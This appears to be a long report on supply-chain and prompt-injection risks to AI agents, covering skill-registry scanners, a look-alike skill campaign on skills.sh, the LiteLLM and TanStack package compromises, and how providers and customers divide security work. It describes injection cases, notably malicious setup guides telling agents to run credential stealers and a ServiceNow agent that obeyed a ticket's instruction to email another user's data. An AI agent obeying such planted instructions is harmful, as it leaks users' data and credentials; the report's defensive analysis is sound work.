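ClawHub now runs three kinds of scanner on its skills. VirusTotal compares files with known malware. A pattern scanner looks for risky code and text. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses a language model to help judge whether a skill's instructions give an agent too much power or hide what it does. Koc, Rivera and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).

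At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

The registry combines the scanners' findings with other information, such as where a skill came from, to reach a verdict. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills that received each verdict.

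| Registry's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern scanner | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal detects malware in files, whereas SkillSpector flags skills that request broad permissions or are poorly documented. A suspicious verdict is a reason to review a skill, not proof that it is malicious. One skill marked suspicious controls Roku televisions and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it doesn't properly disclose that it can also take commands through the messaging service Telegram.

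No simple rule for combining the scanners works well. If ClawHub blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would stop 156 of the 206 malicious ones but also block more than half the registry. If it blocked only skills that all three flagged, it would stop at most 14 malicious ones, because SkillSpector flagged no more than that. These figures are uncertain because a language model, rather than a person, gave almost all the verdicts. Koc and colleagues therefore measure disagreement and make no claim about how many skills are malicious.

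### The look-alike skills on skills.sh

skills.sh is a registry that belongs to Vercel, the hosting company. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign there in July 2026 that combined a look-alike with a change after approval. On 2 July someone set up an organisation with nearly the same name as the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's code and skills. The copied skills began to collect installs by 5 July, when their files were still harmless.

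On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the skills, with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, so a reviewer who read only those would have seen nothing wrong. An agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

The same attacker also published two malicious Python packages that month. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that anyone who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand.

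By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. The number of victims can't be determined from this total because the registry counts installs, not people, so a company that reinstalls a skill on every test machine adds to it each time. The total also combines several related skills, and individual skills had counts near 300,000. If people usually installed the family together, the total would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set, some of them by the same people.

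An install also didn't mean that the malicious program had run. Many agents may never have opened the setup guide. Some users also installed the skills before 11 July, but they account for few of the 1.7 million installs, because the total across six of the skills was only 46,600 that day. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost data.

Zenity (2026) announced on 6 August that it had found dozens of other malicious skills that evade static detection, which inspects a skill without running it. Zenity was launching a service that runs skills in a contained environment, so it had a product to promote, but the skills.sh case supports the general point. TechRadar adds that Zenity found hundreds of reserved names for skills that were still empty. An empty skill passes any review, and its owner can add content later.

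### What each defence misses

A registry can review a skill before listing it. This may catch a malicious description, and a look-alike if the registry compares names. It misses changes made after approval, as with the harmless files of 5 July. It also misses malicious results, which don't exist when the review happens, and harmful combinations, because the registry doesn't know what other tools a customer will connect. Review is unreliable even for attacks it could detect. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries, including 262 in three registries that already had security checks.

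Pinning a version means accepting only the approved files, using the same hash check as for downloaded models. A user who had pinned the skill files of 5 July would not have received the setup guide added six days later. Pinning works less well for a hosted tool, because the code runs on someone else's server. Replywell can pin the tool's description, but the code can change without altering it. Pinning also doesn't catch anything that was malicious from the start, including a look-alike, or address the risks from tool results or from combinations of tools. It delays security fixes until someone approves the new version.

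The author of a tool can sign its description, and the customer's software can check the signature. An attacker who takes over the registry or the host can't alter a signed description without the author's key. A signature also exposes a look-alike, but only if the customer already knows which key belongs to the real author. The person behind the false Paperclip skills could have signed them with a valid key of their own. Signing does not detect malicious descriptions, later changes by the author, malicious results or harmful combinations. ClawHub had proposed signing but not introduced it when Koc and colleagues wrote.

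Declared permissions limit what a tool or skill can do itself. If the parcel tracker's declared permissions cover only the courier's website, the sandbox blocks any other connection. This contains a look-alike or a later change to the tool if the attack needs extra access. It doesn't stop an attack that works within the declared permissions, such as a look-alike tracker that keeps addresses. It also doesn't stop a malicious description or result from steering the agent towards a different tool. If the tracker's description leads the agent to send an email, the agent uses the email tool's permission, not the tracker's. Harmful combinations of tools also get through, because each tool stays within its own limits.

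A skill's permissions also have to match what the customer thinks they approved. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a skill that makes animated images but could also download ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. In the systems they studied, approving a skill once let it read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

### A proof about permissions

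Bhardwaj's SkillFortify tries to prove before installation that a skill stays within its declared permissions. It covers eight resources, such as files, the network and the command line, and ranks access to each as none, read, write or admin. It works out I(r), the most access the skill might need to resource r, from the skill's text and code. D(r) is the access to r that the skill's author declares. The skill passes if I(r) ≤ D(r) for every resource.

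Suppose the tracker comes as a skill that declares only read access to the network. If its instructions contain a system command, SkillFortify infers write access to the command line. The skill then fails because it declares no access to the command line.

The proof depends on deliberate overestimation. If U(r) is the access the skill really uses, then

U(r) ≤ I(r) ≤ D(r)

so a skill that passes never uses more than it declared. The weak point is the first inequality. It holds only for behaviour that SkillFortify models, which it recognises from signs such as web addresses, system commands and certain keywords. A plain sentence that asks the agent to share a shopper's history with a partner might contain none of these, and written instructions are where most of the flaws in malicious skills have been. Passing also doesn't mean that a skill is harmless. A skill that openly declares access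 to files and the network can pass and then steal files.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 artificial skills, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones (92.6%) and raised no false alarms, though the harmless skills were an easy test because they contained nothing that might look suspicious. It caught four of eight look-alikes and none of the eight cases in which a public skill took the name of a company's private one, which can't be detected from the skill's content alone. Simple pattern matching made all 250 detections, and the more elaborate data-flow analysis added none.

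SkillFortify also misses malicious results, and code that a skill downloads after installation. Its lockfile can detect changes to files but not to a hosted tool. Bhardwaj leaves harmful combinations to future work.

### Checks while the agent runs

A program can also inspect text before it reaches the agent. SkillGate (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines skills as a user installs them and text that MCP servers return. It searches for 530 suspicious patterns and sends only the matching passages to a language model to judge. In a test on 1,650 skills, it caught 76.9% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones.

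False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in the January scan, 100,000 skills would include 160 malicious ones. SkillGate would catch about 123 of them and flag about 1,130 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Its designers also assume an attacker who doesn't know SkillGate is there. By default, text that matches none of the patterns skips the language model check, so an attacker who studied the patterns could avoid them. SkillGate can catch malicious descriptions and results, and a changed skill when it arrives again. It misses look-alikes with innocent text and combinations of skills because it judges each text separately.

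Checking the agent's actions protects better against harmful combinations of tools. Once a session has read order records, Replywell's harness could refuse to send email to any address except the shopper's own. The rule works whether the instruction came from a tool's description, a tool's result or the shopper, and whether the tool was malicious from the start or changed later. It would also block some legitimate requests, such as a shopper asking to send a receipt to an accountant. The harness could ask a person to approve those, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

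This check still misses harm that looks like normal work. A tracking tool could falsely report that a sofa never arrived, leading the agent to refund it. A look-alike tracker that returns correct results would receive each shopper's address because the job requires it, so the agent's use of it would not look unusual.

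## Software packages beneath the agent

A check on an agent's actions covers only the model's tool calls. Much of the code in the harness that applies the check comes from free packages that Replywell's engineers didn't write. A malicious package can read Replywell's keys without any tool call.

### Direct and indirect dependencies

A dependency is a package that a program needs to run. Suppose Replywell's engineers install a framework for building agents. The framework is a direct dependency because they chose it. The framework needs a second package that sends requests to different models, and that package needs a third for network connections. These two are indirect dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically and the engineers may never have heard of.

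Packages come from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A program's requirements often allow a range of versions, such as "1.80 or later", and the installer picks the newest one that fits. Replywell can therefore receive new code from a stranger even when nobody at Replywell has changed anything. Some packages also run code during installation, before any program uses them.

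A registry accepts a new version from anyone who presents the project's publishing credential. Anyone who steals that credential can release an altered version under the real name, and every installer that requests the newest version will download it. Checking the name might expose a look-alike skill, but it doesn't help here because the name is genuine. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that these attacks lead to more attacks, because the malware searches developers' machines for other publishing credentials.

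### Why model routers are valuable targets

Replywell may want to use models from several companies, each with its own request format and prices. A router is a program that accepts requests in one format and passes each to the right company, so it needs a key for every company. The security company Integrity360 points out that LiteLLM, a popular free router, collects credentials by design. The agent frameworks CrewAI, DSPy and OpenHands all depend on LiteLLM, so many developers have installed it without choosing to.

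An attacker who breaks into a router can steal all its model keys at once and resell the access, as attackers did after breaching the hosting platforms. Routers also tend to run alongside other valuable secrets. The malware in LiteLLM took cloud credentials and database passwords too, so even a company that used LiteLLM with only one model could have lost a great deal.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

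The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for known flaws. Its maker, Aqua Security (2026), reports that attackers exploited a faulty setting in Trivy's automated build system in late February and stole a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

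Hartman and Johnson (2026) attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. They describe how the attack spread from Trivy to npm packages, ready-made containers on Docker Hub, tools from the security company Checkmarx and, on 24 March, LiteLLM.

LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner whenever it built a new release. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives their current understanding of the attack and attributes it to three weaknesses. LiteLLM did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and it kept long-lived publishing keys in environment variables. All the build steps also shared one environment, so Trivy could read those keys even though it had no need to publish anything.

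LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that the attacker altered versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of the Python package. The malware was designed to collect environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and send them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI and did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer who read the source would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM reported that its cloud service was unaffected, as was its official container image, which pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

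The malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 was discovered because of a bug. The release contained a file that ran whenever Python started, and the file started Python again, so copies of Python multiplied until the machine crashed. This happened to an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, whose code editor had an MCP plugin that installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports minimal damage and no loss of user data.

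### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

According to LiteLLM's notice, the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports that 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the 40-minute figure were right, PyPI would have blocked the packages before anyone had reported them. The notice advises anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the altered versions, which is sensible whichever figure is right.

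The download counts differ too. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports a count of 46,996 over 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over its longer window. PyPI used its count to estimate how many installations had no fixed version. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so the share that took the altered versions was roughly

119,000 / (152 × 1,700) = 0.46

Nearly half of all installations therefore accepted whatever was newest.

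Like the installs on skills.sh, neither download count measures the number of victims. The counts could be too high because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Version 1.82.7 also had its malicious code only in LiteLLM's gateway server, so a program that used other parts of the package might never have run it. The counts could also be too low, because a company could download the package once and copy it to many machines.

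### The May wave and short-lived credentials

TanStack is a popular family of free JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes. The attacker exploited the short-lived tokens that npm accepted from TanStack's automated release process, rather than stealing a long-lived publishing key.

TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how the attacker got into that process. Anyone could propose a change to TanStack's code, and an automated test ran the proposed code before a maintainer approved it. The test shared a cache of packages with the release process, and the attacker's code planted altered files there before the attacker withdrew the proposal. About eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. The release process then loaded the altered files, which took a publishing token from the machine's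 memory.

Mini Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading malware program, stole credentials from machines that installed infected packages, looked for other packages the victim maintained, and published infected versions of those. Mend's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026) counts 172 packages and 403 malicious versions across npm and PyPI on 11 and 12 May.

The AI company Mistral was also affected, through one developer's device. Downloads were again a poor measure of harm. According to Mistral (2026), the altered npm packages could not run their malicious code because they referred to a missing file, and the altered PyPI package ran its code only on Linux and only when a program loaded it.

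OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company found the malware on two employees' devices, and that the attacker accessed a limited set of internal code repositories and stole a small amount of credential material. The company found no evidence that the attacker had reached user data or production systems, or altered its software. The repositories also held certificates that computers use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. The company replaced them as a precaution and asked Mac users to update their applications by 12 June. It had been introducing a waiting period for new packages since an earlier attack, but the two devices didn't have it yet.

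Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, suffered more. Malicious code ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first TanStack release. The company replaced the credentials it believed the attacker had taken but missed one, much as the Trivy team had done. An attacker used it to copy all of the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the repositories included the names and email addresses of some business contacts. Neither the company nor the outside investigators it hired found any tampering with the code it delivers to users, and the attacker did not reach customers' production systems.

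An outside researcher reported the TanStack attack within about half an hour, partly because the malware broke TanStack's tests and drew attention, but a minute was enough for the attack to succeed at Grafana Labs. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't let a project remove a version that other packages depend on. People could still install them while TanStack waited for npm's staff to act, and TanStack didn't know how many had.

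### Miasma

On 1 June, security companies found a similar worm, Miasma, in packages for Red Hat's cloud console. Hackread's *Miasma Malware Hits 32 Red Hat Packages via Compromised GitHub Account* reports at least 32 affected packages and 96 malicious versions. The attacker had taken over a GitHub account and used it to add malicious code, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026).

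Red Hat told customers they didn't need to do anything. It published no new version of the console during the attack, and its publishing process removes scripts that run at installation. Removing them helps defend against this kind of worm, but it wouldn't have stopped the altered LiteLLM or Mistral packages for Python, whose code ran when Python or the package started.

By 3 June a second wave had reached 57 more packages, according to the security company Securonix (2026). One was the official server package of Vapi.ai, a platform for voice agents, with more than 408,000 downloads a month. That figure reflects the package's usual downloads, not installations of the altered version.

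### What would have stopped the March attack

TeamPCP first had to run altered code inside LiteLLM's build system, then get LiteLLM's users to install the altered package. A defence could have stopped the attack at either step.

A lock file pins every package a program uses, including indirect dependencies, by recording its exact version and a hash of its contents. A company with a lock file from before 24 March would have kept its old, safe version of LiteLLM unless someone updated the file during the attack. Willison also reported that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them set no version limit that would have excluded the altered releases.

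A version label without a checksum offers weaker protection because, on GitHub, a project's owner can move the label to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 labels on Trivy's add-on for automated builds, so a company that requested the same label it had used the week before could have received malicious code.

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days; PyPI uses three days as its example. A three-day wait would have protected LiteLLM's users, since the altered versions were removed the same day. It would probably have protected LiteLLM itself too, because the attack on Trivy was public within three days of the malicious release. But waiting only helps if someone finds the malware in time. Detection doesn't depend entirely on early victims, because security companies scan new releases. Still, malware that caused no crashes and did nothing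 for a week could go unnoticed until after the waiting period.

Publishing without long-lived keys, which PyPI calls Trusted Publishing, lets a registry accept a short-lived token from one named build process. With it, TeamPCP would have found no PyPI key in LiteLLM's environment variables. But LiteLLM would have had to publish from a different system, because PyPI did not support its build service, CircleCI. It would also have needed to separate scanning from publishing, or the scanner might have obtained a short-lived token itself, as the malware did at TanStack.

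Old keys can undo the benefit of Trusted Publishing if they still work. Mistral's release process already used Trusted Publishing, but the attacker's upload bypassed it, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026). Apparently, some other credential could still be used to publish the package.

A signed build record states which source code and build process produced a package, and its signature makes changes detectable. The attacker skipped LiteLLM's normal release process, so a genuine record could not have tied the altered package to that process. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, which supplies such records, only after the attack. In March, a rule rejecting packages without a record would also have rejected the genuine LiteLLM.

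These records also failed in May. *"Mini Shai-Hulud" Supply Chain Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI*, an advisory from Uganda's computer emergency team (CERT.UG), describes malicious npm packages that had valid records at a high level of SLSA, a standard for secure builds. The records were accurate because the packages did come from TanStack's build process, which the attacker had taken over.

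A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages in a product and their versions. Replywell could search it for LiteLLM within minutes and know which keys to replace, although the inventory itself does not block attacks.

| Defence | Could it have protected LiteLLM's keys? | Could it have protected LiteLLM's users? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version with checksum | Yes, if applied to Trivy | Yes, unless they updated during the attack |
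| Three-day wait | Probably | Yes |
| No long-lived publishing keys | Yes, with scanning kept separate | Yes, but only LiteLLM could adopt it |
| Signed build records | Uncertain, as the attacker had access to Trivy's release system | Only if LiteLLM had already supplied them |
| Software inventory | No | No, but it would have sped up their response |

The first two were the most practical for a company like Replywell, since they didn't depend on LiteLLM changing anything.

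### Waiting against fixing known flaws

A waiting period also delays security fixes. Let m be the chance that a new release is malicious, w the chance that someone detects the malware during the wait, d the wait in days, and q the daily chance that an attacker exploits the flaw the release fixes. If both kinds of break-in do equal harm, waiting is safer when

m × w > q × d

As an invented example, suppose one release in 20,000 is malicious, researchers detect 95% of malicious releases within three days, and Replywell waits three days before installing updates. The left side is 0.0000475. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and have a one in 1,000 chance of reaching Replywell each day, the right side is 0.003, about 63 times as large, so Replywell should install that fix at once. For a routine update that fixes no flaw, q is zero and waiting is safer.

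The update tools Dependabot and Renovate follow roughly this rule. By default, they skip the waiting period for security updates, according to PyPI. An attacker who controls a package with a known flaw can exploit this exception by releasing malware as the fix. Replywell could test urgent updates on a machine that holds no keys, and have an engineer read the changes first. If Replywell doesn't need the feature that the flaw affects, it could switch the feature off and wait.

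### An inventory for an agent

Two copies of Larkfield's agent could contain identical packages but behave differently because one uses a newer model or has an extra tool. An inventory for an AI system therefore needs to cover models and tools as well as packages.

| Part | What to record | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Company, exact version, adapter and any backup model | When the model company updates it or Replywell switches to the backup |
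| Prompt | A saved copy, its hash and who approved it | When someone edits the agent's settings |
| Tool | Server address, owner, permissions and a hash of the description | Whenever the tool's owner changes it |
| Skill | Source, version and a hash of every file | When the agent loads a new version |
| Packages added in the sandbox | Name, version and hash | When code written by the model installs one |

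Replywell could list the agent's parts when it builds the agent, but every part in the table can change afterwards. The agent receives a tool's description when it connects to the tool's server, and the model may write code that needs a package nobody expected. FutureSearch's engineer received LiteLLM as a dependency that a code editor plugin fetched, so an inventory made when the editor was built could not have included it.

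Replywell therefore also needs a list made while the agent runs. At the start of each session, the harness could log the model's version and the hashes of the prompt, tool descriptions and skills, then add an entry whenever something new loads. If the parcel-tracking firm later announced that an attacker had altered its tool's description for two days in July, Replywell could find every Larkfield session that used the altered text.

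Even this list would have gaps, because Replywell can't hash the weights of a model that another company hosts or the code behind a hosted tool. It has to record what those suppliers report. An attacker who took over the harness could also falsify the list, which is a good reason to send each entry immediately to a separate system where the harness can add records but not change them.

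## How providers and customers divide security work

Replywell has to rely on its suppliers' records for the parts it can't inspect, and Larkfield has to rely on Replywell for nearly everything. Cloud companies faced a simpler version of this problem when businesses first moved their programs onto rented servers. Nobody was sure whether the cloud company or its customer was liable for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), and the industry decided that each was liable for different parts.

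That answer became the shared responsibility model, a published division of security tasks between a cloud provider and its customers. In the usual summary, the provider handles "security of the cloud", meaning the buildings, hardware and the software that runs its services, while customers handle "security in the cloud", meaning their own data, accounts, settings and programs.

How much security work falls to the customer depends on what it rents. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer that rents bare servers looks after the operating system and everything that runs on it. A customer that rents a platform looks after only its own program and data. With finished software, the provider manages the whole application, and the customer decides who may use it, what data goes in and how to set the options. Customers always remain responsible for their data,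 user accounts, devices and configuration choices. Larkfield buys a finished product, so its share of the security work should be small.

### Control, agreement and payment

Lists like these often don't distinguish between who can control a risk, who has agreed to manage it, and who pays when it happens. For agents, the technology news site SiliconANGLE similarly separates who can act, who can stop the action, who can prove what happened, and who pays.

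The theft at Railway shows that the party able to prevent a theft may not be the one that has to pay for it. Only Railway could have restricted the credential that the attacker used, but the charges for stolen model access were billed to customers' accounts. If Railway had not promised to cover whatever the model companies didn't refund, a customer's loss would have depended on how much the company that issued its key refunded.

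A party can also agree to be responsible for something it does not control. Replywell's standard terms might make Larkfield responsible for securing its tokens, although Replywell keeps them in its own vault. Conversely, Replywell may be able to spot an unusual run of refunds without having promised to look for one. A shopper whose address leaks had no control over the agent and agreed to nothing, but still bears part of the harm. Contracts and law largely determine who pays, while the published frameworks mainly cover who should do the security work.

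### How the frameworks treat agents

Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model has three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application that connects to it, and how people use the result. Whoever does the work in a layer generally handles its security tasks, although Microsoft notes that a provider may offer customers some controls as settings.

The customer's tasks include handling prompt injection through "input validation, access controls, and monitoring". Larkfield can narrow the agent's access, but it cannot validate input, because a shopper's message goes straight to Replywell's server and only Replywell can check the text before the model reads it.

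Microsoft has a separate responsibility model for agents. In the accompanying security advice, it asks customers to give agents short-lived tokens with narrow scopes, and to have a person approve risky actions such as sending data outside the company. Microsoft's Agent 365 product helps companies manage their agents, but Microsoft states that the product doesn't enforce how an agent behaves while it runs. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, interprets Microsoft's position as meaning that the customer sets the controls and owns the outcome of actions that agents take under the customer's authority. SoftwareOne considers this position reasonable but not settled.

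AWS had published no AI version of its shared responsibility model by late May 2026, according to *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. Instead, AWS applies its general model to each product. For Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building agents, AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure, according to its *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. For Security Agent, a finished product that tests customers' software for flaws, AWS also takes responsibility for the models and the agents themselves.

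AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four groups by how freely they act, from those that can only read information to those that start work on their own. It lists the controls each group needs, but mostly as things that "organizations must" do. Replywell could use it to plan its own work, but not to learn which controls AWS will supply.

If Replywell built its agents on AgentCore, AWS would divide security work with Replywell, not with Larkfield. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes the policies AWS provides for controlling who can reach each agent, but Replywell would have to write them. Keeping Larkfield's data away from the travel agency would therefore count as security in the cloud, and Replywell's tenants could read each other's orders even if AWS did its whole share.

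CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* argues that dividing responsibility between one provider and one customer doesn't fit a product made from several companies' parts. Its framework has five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component.

In CoSAI's worked example, a prompt injection makes a company's chatbot reveal personal data. The model company is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for isolation that contains the damage, and the application's developer for checking inputs and restricting access to the data. The company using the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and planning for incidents. This division is more realistic for Larkfield than Microsoft's list because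 it assigns the input checks to Replywell.

The frameworks disagree most about what happens as an agent gains freedom. Under CoSAI's scheme, the customer is accountable for an agent's actions if a person starts each one. If a person only approves plans or watches the agent work, accountability for its behaviour moves to the application's developer. Once people handle only exceptions, the developer shares it with the company that supplies the agent platform. (This sits awkwardly with CoSAI's own rule of one accountable party.)

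By contrast, the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, holds an "Agent Owner" ultimately accountable for everything an agent does. The owner can have other companies do the work but can't delegate the accountability, even if its agent passes a job to another agent. The model builds on an earlier scheme that divides 247 control objectives among five roles, from cloud provider to AI customer.

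Suppose Larkfield stops approving each refund and lets the agent issue them alone. Under CoSAI's scheme, more accountability for a bad refund moves to Replywell's suppliers. Under the Alliance's, it stays with the owner, which would probably be Larkfield. CoSAI's approach reflects the fact that Larkfield no longer sees each refund in time to stop it, but it could also reward a customer for supervising less. CoSAI reduces this problem by keeping the customer accountable for the agent's boundaries. If Larkfield set a refund limit of $5,000, it would answer for that limit, and the companies that built the agent would answer for a $6,000 refund that exceeded it.

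### Who can do what for Larkfield

None of these frameworks lists the specific companies behind Larkfield's agent. The table lists them for the main risks, and covers only what each company can do, not what it has agreed to do.

| Risk | Who can prevent it | Who can detect it | Who can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant isolation | Replywell | Replywell, through two-tenant tests and checks on live traffic | Replywell, by taking the faulty part offline; Larkfield, by giving Replywell less data |
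| Model cache | The model company, between its customers; Replywell, between its tenants | Both can test for sharing, but a rival's probe is hard to recognise | Replywell and Larkfield, by keeping secrets out of prompts |
| Sandbox | The sandbox company | The sandbox company; Replywell, for the services a sandbox can contact | Replywell, by keeping credentials and unneeded data out of the sandbox |
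| Model | The model company | The model company; Replywell, by testing each version | Replywell, by restricting actions; Larkfield, by requiring approval for large refunds |
| Tokens | Replywell, which stores them | Replywell; Larkfield and its database company, from access logs | Larkfield, through narrow scopes, address rules and cancellation; Replywell, by cancelling every tenant's tokens |
| Tools | The tool's author; Larkfield, by choosing what to connect | Replywell, by comparing descriptions with approved copies | Replywell, by checking actions; Larkfield, by disconnecting the tool |
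| Packages | The package's maintainers; Replywell, by pinning versions and waiting | The registry and security companies; Replywell, from its inventory | Replywell, by replacing exposed keys; Larkfield, by cancelling its tokens |

Larkfield can help prevent only one of the seven risks, but it can limit the damage from six. It limits damage mostly by giving the agent less access, which makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can read only the last 90 days of orders can't help a shopper with a two-year guarantee.

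Larkfield has the most control over the risk from tokens. If a thief copies its sales records, the evidence is in the logs of Larkfield's own database account, so Larkfield may notice before Replywell does. But to act on that evidence, Larkfield needs to know which requests Replywell's agent really made, and only Replywell has that record.

The database company also affects this risk, even though it may have no contract with Replywell, because it decides the narrowest scope that Larkfield can grant. If that scope is broad, Larkfield cannot keep permissions narrow, even under a framework that makes this the customer's responsibility.

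### The argument from control

The table suggests a rule for dividing the work, which is that responsibility should follow control. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company should be responsible for managing a risk only if it can reduce that risk.
2. If several companies can reduce it, the work should go to the one that can do so most cheaply and reliably.
3. A company can use a control only if it knows the control exists and understands what it does.
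4. In a hosted agent, the provider usually meets these conditions for shared systems and default settings, and the customer usually meets them for its own data, connections and permissions.

Replywell should therefore be responsible for isolation and defaults, and Larkfield for what it connects and allows. Someone could accept this division of risk management and still think that a different company should pay for a loss, perhaps because that company can insure against it more easily.

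The requirement that a company be able to reduce the risk could reward deliberate ignorance. If Replywell chose not to monitor refunds, it could claim that it had no way to detect fraud. The requirement also has to cover controls that a company could have had at reasonable cost. People can then argue about what is reasonable, but the rule is harder to evade.

An old idea in the economics of law is to give the work to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, a party the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. For tenant isolation, that is clearly Replywell, which can add a tenant filter once, while 4,000 tenants would each have to encrypt or withhold their data to get similar protection. It is less clear who should check refunds. Replywell could build one fraud check for everyone, but Larkfield knows that refunds are unusual for made-to-measure sofas but not for broken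 lamps.

Existing frameworks give too little weight to whether customers know about a control. If whoever performs a task is responsible for it, a provider can transfer responsibility to customers by turning the task into a setting. Larkfield would then be responsible for a setting it had never heard of. A provider that wants customers to manage a setting should at least have to tell them that it exists, what the default is and what can go wrong.

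What providers and customers each control varies by product. Customers also differ in what they can assess: a bank with its own security engineers may be able to inspect in detail how a provider isolates its customers from one another, while a small shop might not even understand the permissions on a consent screen.

### Optional protections and risky defaults

Vercel let customers make their saved secrets unreadable, but they had to mark each variable as sensitive. A developer who left a key unmarked could have protected it in a moment. If responsibility depends on control, that developer shares it only if Vercel had made clear that its systems could still decrypt unmarked variables. Only Vercel could have prevented the break-in, which came through an employee's account, and it could have protected every customer by marking variables as sensitive automatically.

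A default matters most for customers who never change it. Let m be the number of such customers, p the yearly chance that a missing protection leads to a loss, L the size of the loss, and h the yearly cost of working with the protection. Turning the protection on by default saves

m × (pL − h)

Suppose 3,000 of Replywell's 4,000 tenants never change a particular setting. If p is 1%, L is $20,000 and h, the yearly cost to each tenant in lost convenience, is $50, protecting them by default saves 3,000 × ($200 − $50) = $450,000 a year. If h is $300, the same default loses $300,000 a year. These figures are invented. For Vercel's marking, replacing an occasional forgotten key probably costs much less than letting a thief use one.

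The dispute between ServiceNow and AppOmni is harder. ServiceNow sells software companies use for support tickets and other internal work, and its AI agents can call on each other for help. In late 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni put an instruction in a ticket telling any agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the agent that read the ticket obeyed and brought in other agents that could look up records and send email.

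The agents acted with the permissions of whoever had started them, often an administrator. A person who could do little more than file a ticket could therefore use an administrator's access through them. The test showed that this was possible, but Costello did not report a real attack of this kind.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating "as designed". It updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risk and credited AppOmni, but left the cooperation on by default. But it quickly fixed BodySnatcher, another flaw Costello's team found, which let an attacker impersonate a user with only that person's email address.

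ServiceNow's argument is reasonable, because customers buy specialised agents so that the agents can share a job. Costello conceded that the only real fix, putting a person in the loop, would undercut the automation. In the formula, h may be large. But Costello also proposed a milder change, which was to keep cooperation off until a customer turns it on. Companies that want it could still enable it after reading about the risk.

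Costello's proposal would disrupt companies that rely on the cooperation without knowing that it is a setting, because their agents would stop finishing some jobs. They would probably notice and turn it back on, whereas a company with the risky default may notice nothing until its data is gone. The proposal is therefore better, at least where agents can run with an administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's email helps by telling customers who read it about the setting, but by next year many companies will have a new administrator who never saw it.

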